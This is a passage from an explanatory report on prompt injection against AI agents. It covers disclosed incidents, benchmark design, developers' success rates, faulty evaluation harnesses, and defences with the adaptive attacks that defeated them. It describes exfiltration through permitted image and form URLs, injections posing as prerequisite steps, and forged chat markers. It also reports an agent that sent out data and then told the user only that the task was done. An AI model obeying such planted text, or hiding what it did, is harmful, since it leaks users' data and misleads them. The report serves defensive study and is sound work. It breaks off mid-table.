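So 4,000 is roughly what npm would have counted in an ordinary eight-hour period, including the usual automatic traffic. The count can also miss machines, since a company's internal mirror may download a package once and pass it on to many employees. Microsoft's security team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026), so some real computers did receive it, but nobody has published a reliable number.

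The harm on those computers seems to have been small. The added line only installed OpenClaw. Plate, who works for another security company, Endor Labs, found that it did not install or start OpenClaw's background service. His account fits the package better than Likhith's warning that OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with wide access to the machine and so gives an attacker a lasting foothold. Rizwan reports no theft of user data, and an audit found no other unauthorised releases. However, whoever held the token could have installed any other program instead of OpenClaw.

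### Later cases

Another product had the same gap as Copilot in its list of permitted sites. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison describes a January 2026 attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, some of them financial or medical, to a stranger's Google Form. Superhuman's rules let the program load images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. A Google Form can save whatever text is in the address that a browser opens. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

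In 2026 Salt Labs reported a flaw in Manus, an agent that carries out long tasks on its own computer. An email could lead Manus to run code, and the warning to the user came after the code had run, when it could help with clean-up but was too late for the user to refuse. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier attack that did not require Manus to run anything unusual. A researcher got Manus to visit a web page and, in doing so, reveal the address and password of the machine it was working on. The researcher could then log in and take full control of the machine.

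Some flaws are mostly in the code around the model. AgenticMail gives agents their own email addresses. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-57495*, an email from any outsider could restart the owner's Claude Code session with permission checks turned off, and the software pasted the email's sender, subject and preview into the prompt. The two parts of the program that received these emails did not check that they came from the owner, although another part had such a check. A more resistant model might have ignored the email, but ordinary code should have discarded it before it reached any model.

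Other companies also repeated Cline's mistake. In a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, six months after the Cline compromise, the company Novee showed that a single issue from a stranger could compromise agent workflows in projects of the model developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the companies were running their own agents with the default settings, and that the possible results included stolen credentials and tampered software. All three released mitigations.

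Such reports do not always show that an attack works reliably. The Hacker News (2026) covered an attack on xAI's Grok chat that the security company Adversa had tried 20 times since June, with a 40% success rate. Adversa reported no criminal use of the attack. The same month, the security company Varonis disclosed three flaws in the consumer version of Copilot that could let an attacker take data from connected apps, but only if the victim clicked a prepared link.

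### Who has used these attacks?

Most of the named cases are demonstrations in which researchers attacked a product or a copy of it, told the maker, and published after the maker fixed the problem or after they gave up on a fix. These demonstrations show that an attack was possible at the time, but usually show little about how often it would succeed against other people.

The issue of 28 January was an attempted attack on a live project. The release of 17 February caused confirmed harm, because people received software they had not asked for and Cline had to investigate every release it had made in two months. The injection probably connects the two. If it does, text planted for an agent led to damage outside a test.

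The incident is still weak evidence of criminal use such as theft or extortion. Using a stolen token is presumably illegal whatever the motive, but nobody has reported a ransom demand or a sale of data. Bargury found that a day earlier glthub-actions had probed a test project of the software company New Relic that invited researchers to look for flaws, and he thinks the episode fits a research demonstration better than a malicious campaign. Plate compares it to a prank. Chris Hughes of Zenity, however, told The Hacker News that the risk "is no longer theoretical". Both views fit the facts, because the intrusion may have been a prank but it went far enough that the intruder could have attacked every new user of the program.

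The AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer and the few malicious injections in Google's web search show that people write prompt injections, but they don't show whether any agent outside a test followed one.

Few crimes of this kind are known, perhaps partly because they are hard to notice. The victim of the Copilot attack would have seen a broken image, and when an agent follows an attacker's instructions, the logs show permitted actions taken with valid credentials. Unlike researchers, criminals don't publish their successful attacks. But they may also not have needed prompt injection yet, because easier methods such as ordinary phishing work well. There isn't enough public evidence to tell these explanations apart.

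### What the companies repaired

The repairs whose details are public changed the software around the model. Reddy and Gujral describe changes to Copilot that strip links and images from outside content, and they report options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. Rizwan writes that any future agent that handles Cline's issues will have read-only tools and no command access. None of these accounts mentions retraining a model. The table lists the repair that the flaw in Manus calls for, which may differ from what the company did.

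| Case | Entry point | Permission used | Missing check | Repair | Model or workflow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email from an outsider | Copilot's access to internal files, and the browser's freedom to load images | Whether internal data was leaving in an image's address | Strip links and images from outside content; restrict the use of outside messages | Workflow |
| Cline | Title of a public issue | The agent's command access and the shared cache, then the release token | Who could instruct the agent, and who had written the cached files | Remove the agent; stop using the cache in release jobs; abolish long-lived npm tokens | Workflow |
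| Superhuman | Email from an outsider | Access to the inbox, and image loading from a Google site | Whether a permitted site could store data for a stranger | A fix for a flaw that came from the image-loading rule | Workflow |
| Manus (Salt Labs) | Email from an outsider | Running code | The user's approval before the code ran | Needed: hold the code until the user has answered | Workflow |
| AgenticMail | Email from an outsider | The owner's coding session, with permission checks off | Whether the sender was the owner | New versions of the affected packages | Workflow |

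## How often do injections succeed against current agents?

Few researchers who attacked real products published a success rate, so most figures come from staged tests. In the newest of these tests, a single planted instruction rarely works against the best models. Attackers succeed more often when they can try again. Results also vary between tests, and the rate for the same model can be under 4% in one and 52% in another. A success rate therefore means little without the setting, the number of attempts and the protections in place.

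### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Choi and colleagues used for their data injections, is the most popular of these tests. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, gave each of the benchmark's four simulated settings its own data, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, and tools that read or change the data. A run in the banking setting might go like this:

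1. The harness gives the agent a user task, which is to pay the bill in a file called bill-december-2023.txt.
2. The test software has already put the attacker's text in a place that the agent will read, such as the bill itself. The text asks the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.
3. The agent reads the bill and proposes tool calls, which the harness runs on the simulated bank.
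4. When the agent has finished, ordinary code compares the bank's data before and after the run. One function checks whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether the attacker got any money.

Some earlier benchmarks used a language model to judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

In each setting, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal. For the office, chat, travel and bank settings in turn, the number of pairs is

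40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

which makes 629 security cases from 97 user tasks. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Researchers can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, to find out whether it is capable of the task at all.

AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. For example, suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains an injected instruction to send the attacker money. If the agent makes both payments, the run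 counts toward the attack success rate but not toward utility under attack. If it reads the bill and stops, the run counts toward neither. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%, so that score is only informative alongside the other two.

On a 2024 benchmark, no model completed more than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. Against GPT-4o, a planted message that addressed the model and the user by their correct names succeeded in 47.7% of cases. Getting either name wrong roughly halved the success rate. Success also varied widely by task. Attacks in the chat setting worked 92% of the time, while one that required booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal details never worked. GPT-4o often did only one of the two, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack.

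### Tasks that the agent cannot plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. To pay the December bill, for example, an agent reads a file and sends money, and it can plan both steps before it reads anything. Xiang and colleagues give the same count and warn that so few such tasks give a "false sense" of how useful an agent remains under a defence. A defence that forbids any departure from the first plan barely reduces an agent's usefulness in AgentDojo, but it could ruin an agent that fixes software or shops online.

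AgentDojo also contains few outside instructions that the agent should follow. A defence can therefore score well by ignoring all outside instructions, although a real checkout page may legitimately include an instruction to log in first.

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has more tools available. *AutoDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark that also runs on AgentDyn's tasks, classifies only 18 of the 60 as fully specified by the user's request.

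Li and colleagues were also stricter about where an attacker could write. One AgentDojo case puts the attack in the main text of a website belonging to a colleague called Dora, so the agent has some reason to think she wrote the request. AgentDyn puts its web attacks in advertising banners, which outsiders can buy.

With 28 attackers' goals, AgentDyn has 560 security cases. Without any added defence, four models had these scores:

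| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 11.9% |

Claude and Llama have the same attack success rate, but Llama failed nine tenths of the ordinary tasks. It may have failed many of the attackers' tasks for the same reason.

Li and colleagues focused on these older models because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attack wording that AgentDyn uses. They say that their attacks are weak against the latest models, and that they mainly wanted to find out how much defences reduce the useful work agents do. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removes a protection that many products have.

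### Recent figures from developers

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on the model and its safety tests, with a major release. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI both include tests that use attacks from Gray Swan, a security company that holds public contests, called arenas, in which people plant text to try to make agents do harm. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed its version of the test with Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

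The rows below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. "Safeguards" are protections that a developer adds around a model.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success | Who tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 1,810 contest attacks on coding, tool use and computer use | Up to 15 per scenario | 8.5%, safeguards on | Gray Swan, for OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated attacks through outside content | Average over attacks | 0.21% | OpenAI |
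| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 1,130 contest attacks in 28 scenarios of the same three kinds | 1; up to 15 | 0.2%; 2.0% | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Not a per-attempt figure | 0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Coding, against an attacker that adapts | 1 | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attack tool |
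| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a graphical interface | 1; up to 200 | 17.8%; 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | Anthropic |

The Astra figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and VentureBeat and VentureBeat reported those for the two older Claude models.

Differences between the two companies' tests may explain part of why Opus 5 appears about four times as resistant as Astra in the first and third rows. Both companies also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Its rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% in Anthropic's card, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and 27.0% in OpenAI's card. The two sets of attacks are evidently not equally hard, and the companies may have had different safeguards switched on.

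Different tests can even rank the same models in opposite orders. GPT-5.6 comes in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna. In Anthropic's run of the contest attacks, Sol was the most resistant at 20.0%, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. In OpenAI's own test, described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Luna did best at 2.94% and Sol did worst at 3.77%.

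OpenAI also tested Sol on a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information and approve improper access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how Sol behaves in ordinary use. The result shows how much a measured rate can depend on the situation the tester chooses.

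Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and they show progress. The injection success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Commenting on the Opus 5 results, Bruce Schneier said "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases", though he considers prevention impossible in general.

It is less certain how far this progress extends to new attacks. The contest attacks that OpenAI used date from April or earlier, and Astra came out in September, so nobody had designed them to beat Astra. OpenAI's internal test uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which the company also uses to train its models, so the fall from 3.77% to 0.21% may partly reflect training against the same attacker.

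Success rates also depend heavily on the setting. Injections often succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. A company that looks only at the coding figure could badly underestimate the risk for an agent that operates a desktop.

### What repeated attempts do

An outsider who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

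1 − (1 − p)^k

The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that they all fail. With p = 1% and k = 100,

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

so an agent that resists 99% of attempts would more likely than not give way to a patient attacker.

Real attempts are not independent, and some system cards contain enough figures to check the formula against measurement:

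| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's run | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The measured rate is below the predicted rate in every row, and far below it when there are many attempts.

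The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, and an attack always works in one of them and never works in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% for a single attempt. After 100 attempts it is still 1%, not the 63% the formula gives, because repeating the attack doesn't change the result in any scenario. Real differences between scenarios are less extreme, but whenever p varies between them, the average chance of at least one success can't exceed what the formula gives for the average p. Sending the same text again may also achieve little, since text that failed once will often fail again.

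An attacker who learns from failure pushes the figure the other way. Suppose that the first attempt has a 1% chance and that each failure teaches the attacker enough to add one percentage point to the next. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × ... × 0.90) ≈ 43%

while the formula with a constant 1% gives under 10%. An outsider who emails a company usually can't see why an attempt failed, which makes learning harder. But many products are on sale to anyone, so an attacker can practise on their own copy, as Khan did with Cline, and send the victim only the version that works. The company then sees one attempt, and the single-attempt rate for ordinary attacks is the wrong one to use.

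Many attackers don't care which victim they get. If an attacker plants one text where 10,000 similar agents read it, and each agent has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the expected number of successes is 20. That expectation is the same whether or not the agents' failures are independent, but if the failures are closely linked, the actual number could usually be zero and occasionally thousands.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded, down from 8.0% for the model alone. The 1.4% is a share of all attacks, not the chance that all 100 attempts in an environment fail. The successful attacks could be concentrated in a few environments or spread across many.

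### How much a zero proves

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the 0% attack success rate in 129 scenarios. The result is impressive, especially if these are the same 129 web environments that Anthropic used for Opus 4.8. Professional attackers wrote the injections for those environments, and Anthropic had kept the environments out of training.

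Still, a run of failed attacks does not prove that the true success rate is zero. In *NetInjectBench*, a test for agents that manage computer networks, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) report that one of their systems took no unsafe action in 240 attacks. They calculate that its true rate of unsafe actions could be as high as 1.58% at the 95% confidence level. The same calculation for 0 out of 129 gives an upper limit of about 2.9%. This limit assumes that the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet, which no test can guarantee when attackers choose the scenarios.

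### Tests that fail unnoticed

Xiang and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for using fixed attacks, when a real attacker would change the text until it got past the defence. The AgentDojo paper had already called fixed attacks "unsatisfactory" for measuring robustness, and the benchmark was designed to let other researchers add new ones. But researchers kept using a standard attack message because it is convenient and makes results comparable, and Li and colleagues adopted it for AgentDyn.

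Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them, and Anthropic replaced an earlier Gray Swan benchmark for the same reason. Most of these tests measure only planted instructions, and Choi and colleagues found that a model can resist nearly all of those and still be misled by forged data. A low attack success rate on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist altered invoices or false senders.

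Some benchmark figures are wrong. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, examined an unnamed injection benchmark and found four faults that produced believable numbers and no error messages.

Most of the attacks never reached the agent. The harness planted the attacker's text only if a description of its location exactly matched one of four phrases in the code. For 39 of the 43 attacks, the description did not match, so the harness planted nothing, ran the task anyway and counted the run as an attack.

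The second fault was in the scoring. The harness counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the arguments. For example, a user might ask an agent to check some suppliers against a database, while a planted text asks it to look up their bank details and email them out. The agent has to query the database for the user's task, so the harness could mark it as compromised even if it ignored the attacker. Shaw scored 258 recorded runs by tool name alone and counted 21.7% of attacks as successful. When he checked the arguments in the same runs, the rate was 1.2%.

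The third fault made defences look too restrictive. Many ordinary tasks referred to files that did not exist in the simulated environment, and when they failed, the harness counted these failures as tasks wrongly blocked by the defence. It reported wrongly blocked tasks even for an agent with no defence. The fourth fault was that the harness saved only final percentages, with no record of individual tool calls, so nobody could discover the other three faults from the results.

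Shaw built a harness that saves every call and won't start if the planted text is somewhere the agent won't read. The most striking change was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its measured attack success rate was 62.8% in the faulty benchmark, but none of the 43 attacks in the new one succeeded, even though the model opened the file, email or record with the planted text in 41 of them. Shaw calls the security of another small model "unmeasurable" because it could not produce a valid tool call even for trivial tasks, which a careless test would have mistaken for safety.

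One of the 43 attacks (2.3%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 12.1%. In that attack, the agent sent out the data and told the user only that the task was done.

Shaw audited a single benchmark, so his results don't show how common such faults are. AgentDojo checks what changed in the environment, which should avoid the scoring error. Shaw's own attacks were fixed and rather subtle, and he warns against reading Llama's 0% as evidence that the model is safe.

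*NetInjectBench* supports that warning. Shayoni and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models on 80 attacks each, many of them false approvals or invented emergencies. With no defence, 198 of the 240 runs (82.5%) ended in an unsafe action. Even if the other two models failed all 160 of their runs, Llama must have failed at least 38 of its 80 (47.5%).

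## Can training or filtering make the model ignore injected instructions?

Developers can mark outside text so that the model recognises it, train the model to give that text less weight, or add a detector that looks for injections before the agent acts. All these methods reduce the success of ordinary attacks, often to near zero, but attackers who adapt to them succeed far more often.

### Marking the outside text

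Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed that the harness change outside text before adding it to the context. The system prompt then describes the change and tells the model not to obey any text that has it. The authors, who work at Microsoft, tried three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after the text.
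- **Datamarking** puts a symbol throughout the text, for example in place of every space, so "Please pay the invoice" becomes "Please^pay^the^invoice".
- **Encoding** rewrites the text in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly.

In a test on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword, a warning in the system prompt made almost no difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Delimiters roughly halved the attacks' success rate from about 60%. When the task was to summarise a document, datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread encoded text, so the researchers recommend encoding only for stronger models.

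Hines and colleagues also explained that an attacker who knew the scheme could get around it by typing the closing delimiter, writing without spaces, or, if the code is a simple cipher, writing text that the cipher turns into a readable instruction. They suggested choosing a new marker at random for each request. An attacker's chance of guessing a marker of k characters drawn from a set of N is 1/Nᵏ, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20.

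An attacker can't forge a random marker but may not need to. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters. It worked mainly by breaking typical injection phrases into unfamiliar tokens, so it may protect less well against injections that are worded differently.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the delimiter version of spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues advised against, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The attack used text that imitated the markers of a new chat message. It succeeded in 45.7% of cases with the delimiters and 46.2% without them. We can infer little about datamarking or encoding from this test.

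### Training the model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training models to rank the sources of their instructions and follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. OpenAI currently ranks the system prompt first, then the developer, the user and the tools. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the original work trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels. The 2026 paper extends this to five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily.

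A training example might contain a request to summarise an email that includes an instruction to forward it. Training rewards the model for summarising the email without forwarding it. But many injections conflict less openly with the user's request. The planted sentence in the quarterly report didn't contradict the instruction to send the report to Alice, so the model also has to learn that an outsider may not add to the task.

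A ranking also makes the labels more useful to an attacker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more weight to any text with a privileged label. If the harness mislabels a web page as privileged, or an attacker imitates the label, the model gives that extra weight to the injected instructions.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests conflicts between the system prompt and the user separately from conflicts between the user and a tool result. Models that did well on the first kind did not always do well on the second. Several models were also better at refusing unauthorised tool calls than at ignoring planted text meant to change the language or facts of their answers.

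OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to follow an instruction hierarchy. When He and colleagues attacked it on AgentDojo with five kinds of fixed injection, 47.3% of the injections succeeded on average. An automated attacker that could revise its text up to 248 times succeeded in 37 of 40 deliberately difficult cases.

### Training on examples of attacks

StruQ gives the model one marked channel for the prompt and another for the data, and trains it to ignore instructions in the data channel. In the version for agents that He and colleagues describe, the developer records the actions a model takes on a clean document, adds an injection to the document, and trains the model to take the same actions anyway. If a₁ to a_T are the recorded actions and H′ₜ is the contaminated context before step t, training minimises

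loss = − Σ log P(aₜ | H′ₜ)

The loss is lowest when the model is most likely to do what it would have done without the injection.

SecAlign also shows the model what to avoid. Each training example pairs two responses to the same contaminated input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second. A later version, Meta-SecAlign, is available as an already trained model.

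The attacks in this training came mostly from templates or were written by hand. The training works well against fixed attacks. In tests by He and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign cut the average attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 13.5% to 0.8%. But the share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell, from 40.2% to 29.9%.

### Detecting the injection

The simplest detectors, such as PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small models trained to classify text as harmless or as an injection. The harness runs one on each tool result and withholds anything the detector flags.

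Other detectors test for an injection's effects. DataSentinel gives a model the incoming text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs propose the same tool call, the call probably came from an instruction in the tool results, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

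A third approach reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell from these numbers whether the latest tool result contained an injection. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

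z = w · h + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and a higher z means that an injection is more likely. The probes worked on eight open models, including the very large Kimi-K3. Given one context with an injection and one without, they scored the one with the injection higher 93% to 98% of the time, even for attacks and tasks that were absent from their training.

The probes often detected an injection that the model went on to obey. Dong and colleagues therefore used a probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. In difficult AgentDojo settings, the warning reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero. The agent keeps the document, so it can still finish the user's task.

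The probes also did well on attacks that an automated attacker had rewritten repeatedly. But the attacker selected versions for fooling the agent, not for evading the probes. An attacker that could see the probes' scores would be a harder test.

An accurate detector can also raise many false alarms, because most tool results are harmless. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

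A detector that withholds a whole document can block the user's task along with the attack. If an outsider adds a malicious sentence to the December bill and the detector removes the bill, the money is safe but the agent can't pay the bill. He et al. measured this effect on Qwen3-4B using the imitation chat messages. PromptGuard cut attack success from 46.2% to 0.2%, but the agent then completed only 16.2% of the users' tasks, compared with 31.9% without any defence. An outsider who only wants to disrupt a company's work could exploit this by planting obvious injections.

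### What happened when the attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes attacks on 12 defences. The defences include every type described above except hierarchy training and activation probes. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaking, and the rest are mainly for prompt injection.

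All the attacks repeated the same cycle. The attacker proposes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write the next text. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways:

- **Gradients.** If the attacker has the model's weights, calculus can show which changes of wording make the desired output more likely. The researchers found this unreliable for text and used it only on RPO.
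- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model writes texts, receives a score for each and has its own weights adjusted to produce more of what worked.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites the most promising texts from a large pool, using the target's responses as feedback. In this study the search had up to 800 tries per case.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

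| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt chosen by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on separate channels | Every case tested |
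| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on pairs of responses | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifies incoming text | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies incoming text | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time | 95% |

The figures for the four classifiers and filters are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The MELON figure is for Llama 3.3 70B and an attacker who knew how MELON worked. This attacker wrote instructions that applied only if the agent was doing the user's real task, so the harmful call did not appear in the second run. An attacker without that knowledge still succeeded in 76% of cases.

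Many successful injections presented the attacker's request as a step the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's task, doesn't help against this because the repetition also points the model back to the supposed first step. These injections can look like ordinary office procedure, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also flag many genuine notes.

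#### Why the original results had looked so good

Original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. The developers had usually tested their defences on fixed collections of known attacks, and some had used similar attacks to design or train the defence. Others had used automated attacks, but took them unchanged from earlier work and ran them with little computing time. Image recognition researchers had made the same mistake years earlier.

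Results for GPT-5 Mini show that testing with a fixed attack can be misleading. AgentDojo's standard message never succeeded against this model, with or without any of the seven added defences in the comparison. A developer who tested one of these defences only on this model might have credited the defence with stopping the attack. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model and in 47% to 81% with a defence.

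#### What the 90% does and doesn't mean

A case counted as a success if any one of up to 800 texts worked, so these figures don't measure the chance that a single malicious email succeeds. The attacker also had more feedback than most outsiders get, since it could see the agent's responses and, for the detectors, a confidence score.

The two measures differed widely in the contest. In the challenge with MELON, at most 2.4% of submitted texts succeeded against any one model, but participants beat every challenge in the contest. In each of 29 cases that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them.

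Some defences did increase the number of tries an attack needed. Successful searches typically took 14 tries against Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against the version with Meta-SecAlign training. That increase could deter somebody who sends each text by hand, but it would barely hinder an automated attacker.

### Why more attacks can give less protection

Training on hand-written attacks had failed, so an obvious remedy was to train on thousands of new ones found by an automated attacker. Researchers tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training data.

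They ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 cases from AgentDyn and kept every attack text that worked. They then trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each generator's collection. They used two training methods: imitation of recorded good behaviour, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. The two models and two methods gave four setups for comparing the generators.

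The test used 40 AgentDojo cases and three kinds of attack that were not used in training. The table shows the success rate of the most successful attack and the results for the paper's own attack generator, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
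| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, with 7,132 compared with 4,282 for Qwen3-4B. But its larger collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four setups.

He and colleagues think the generators kept reusing a few tricks. Rewarding a generator for each success tends to reinforce any trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both generators' training also encourages variety, but measures it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it met this requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

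PIPETTE-Red rewards new strategies instead of new wording. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the system condenses these descriptions into 32 basic strategies. Another model judges how completely the known strategies explain a new attack, giving a score E from 0 to 1. The extra reward is

variety reward = S × (1 − E)

where S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A familiar trick in new words has an E near 1, so it earns almost nothing extra. The system updates its strategies every 25 training steps, so a new trick also stops earning the reward once it becomes familiar.

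The comparison between RL-Hammer and PISmith is weaker evidence than "three of four" suggests. With 40 cases, each case counts for 2.5 percentage points. The two Llama results differ by one case and two cases, and the one result in PISmith's favour also differs by a single case. Only reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B shows a large gap, 19 cases against 11. The experiment shows that a bigger collection does not guarantee a better defence, but it does not show that a bigger collection usually makes the defence worse.

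PIPETTE-Red had the lowest rate in all four setups, which is more convincing. But it also found the most attacks, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. Nobody has checked the scoring model's variety scores against human judgement.

#### Keeping the agent useful

Training on attacks can make an agent abandon its task whenever a document looks suspicious. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama 3.1 8B completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because an agent that resists an attack but abandons its task gets the same zero reward as one that obeys the attacker.

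The full PIPETTE method trains the agent to check, before each tool call, whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it and whether the call serves the user's goal. It also gives feedback on individual tokens. The developer, who knows where the injection is, calculates the model's probability of writing each token twice, once with the model told to ignore the injection and once with it told to obey. Training then favours tokens that are more likely when the model is told to ignore the injection.

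With this method, the three models that He and colleagues tested against revising attackers did almost as well on ordinary tasks as before, or slightly better. Attack success under the stronger of two automated searches fell sharply:

| Model | Before PIPETTE | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
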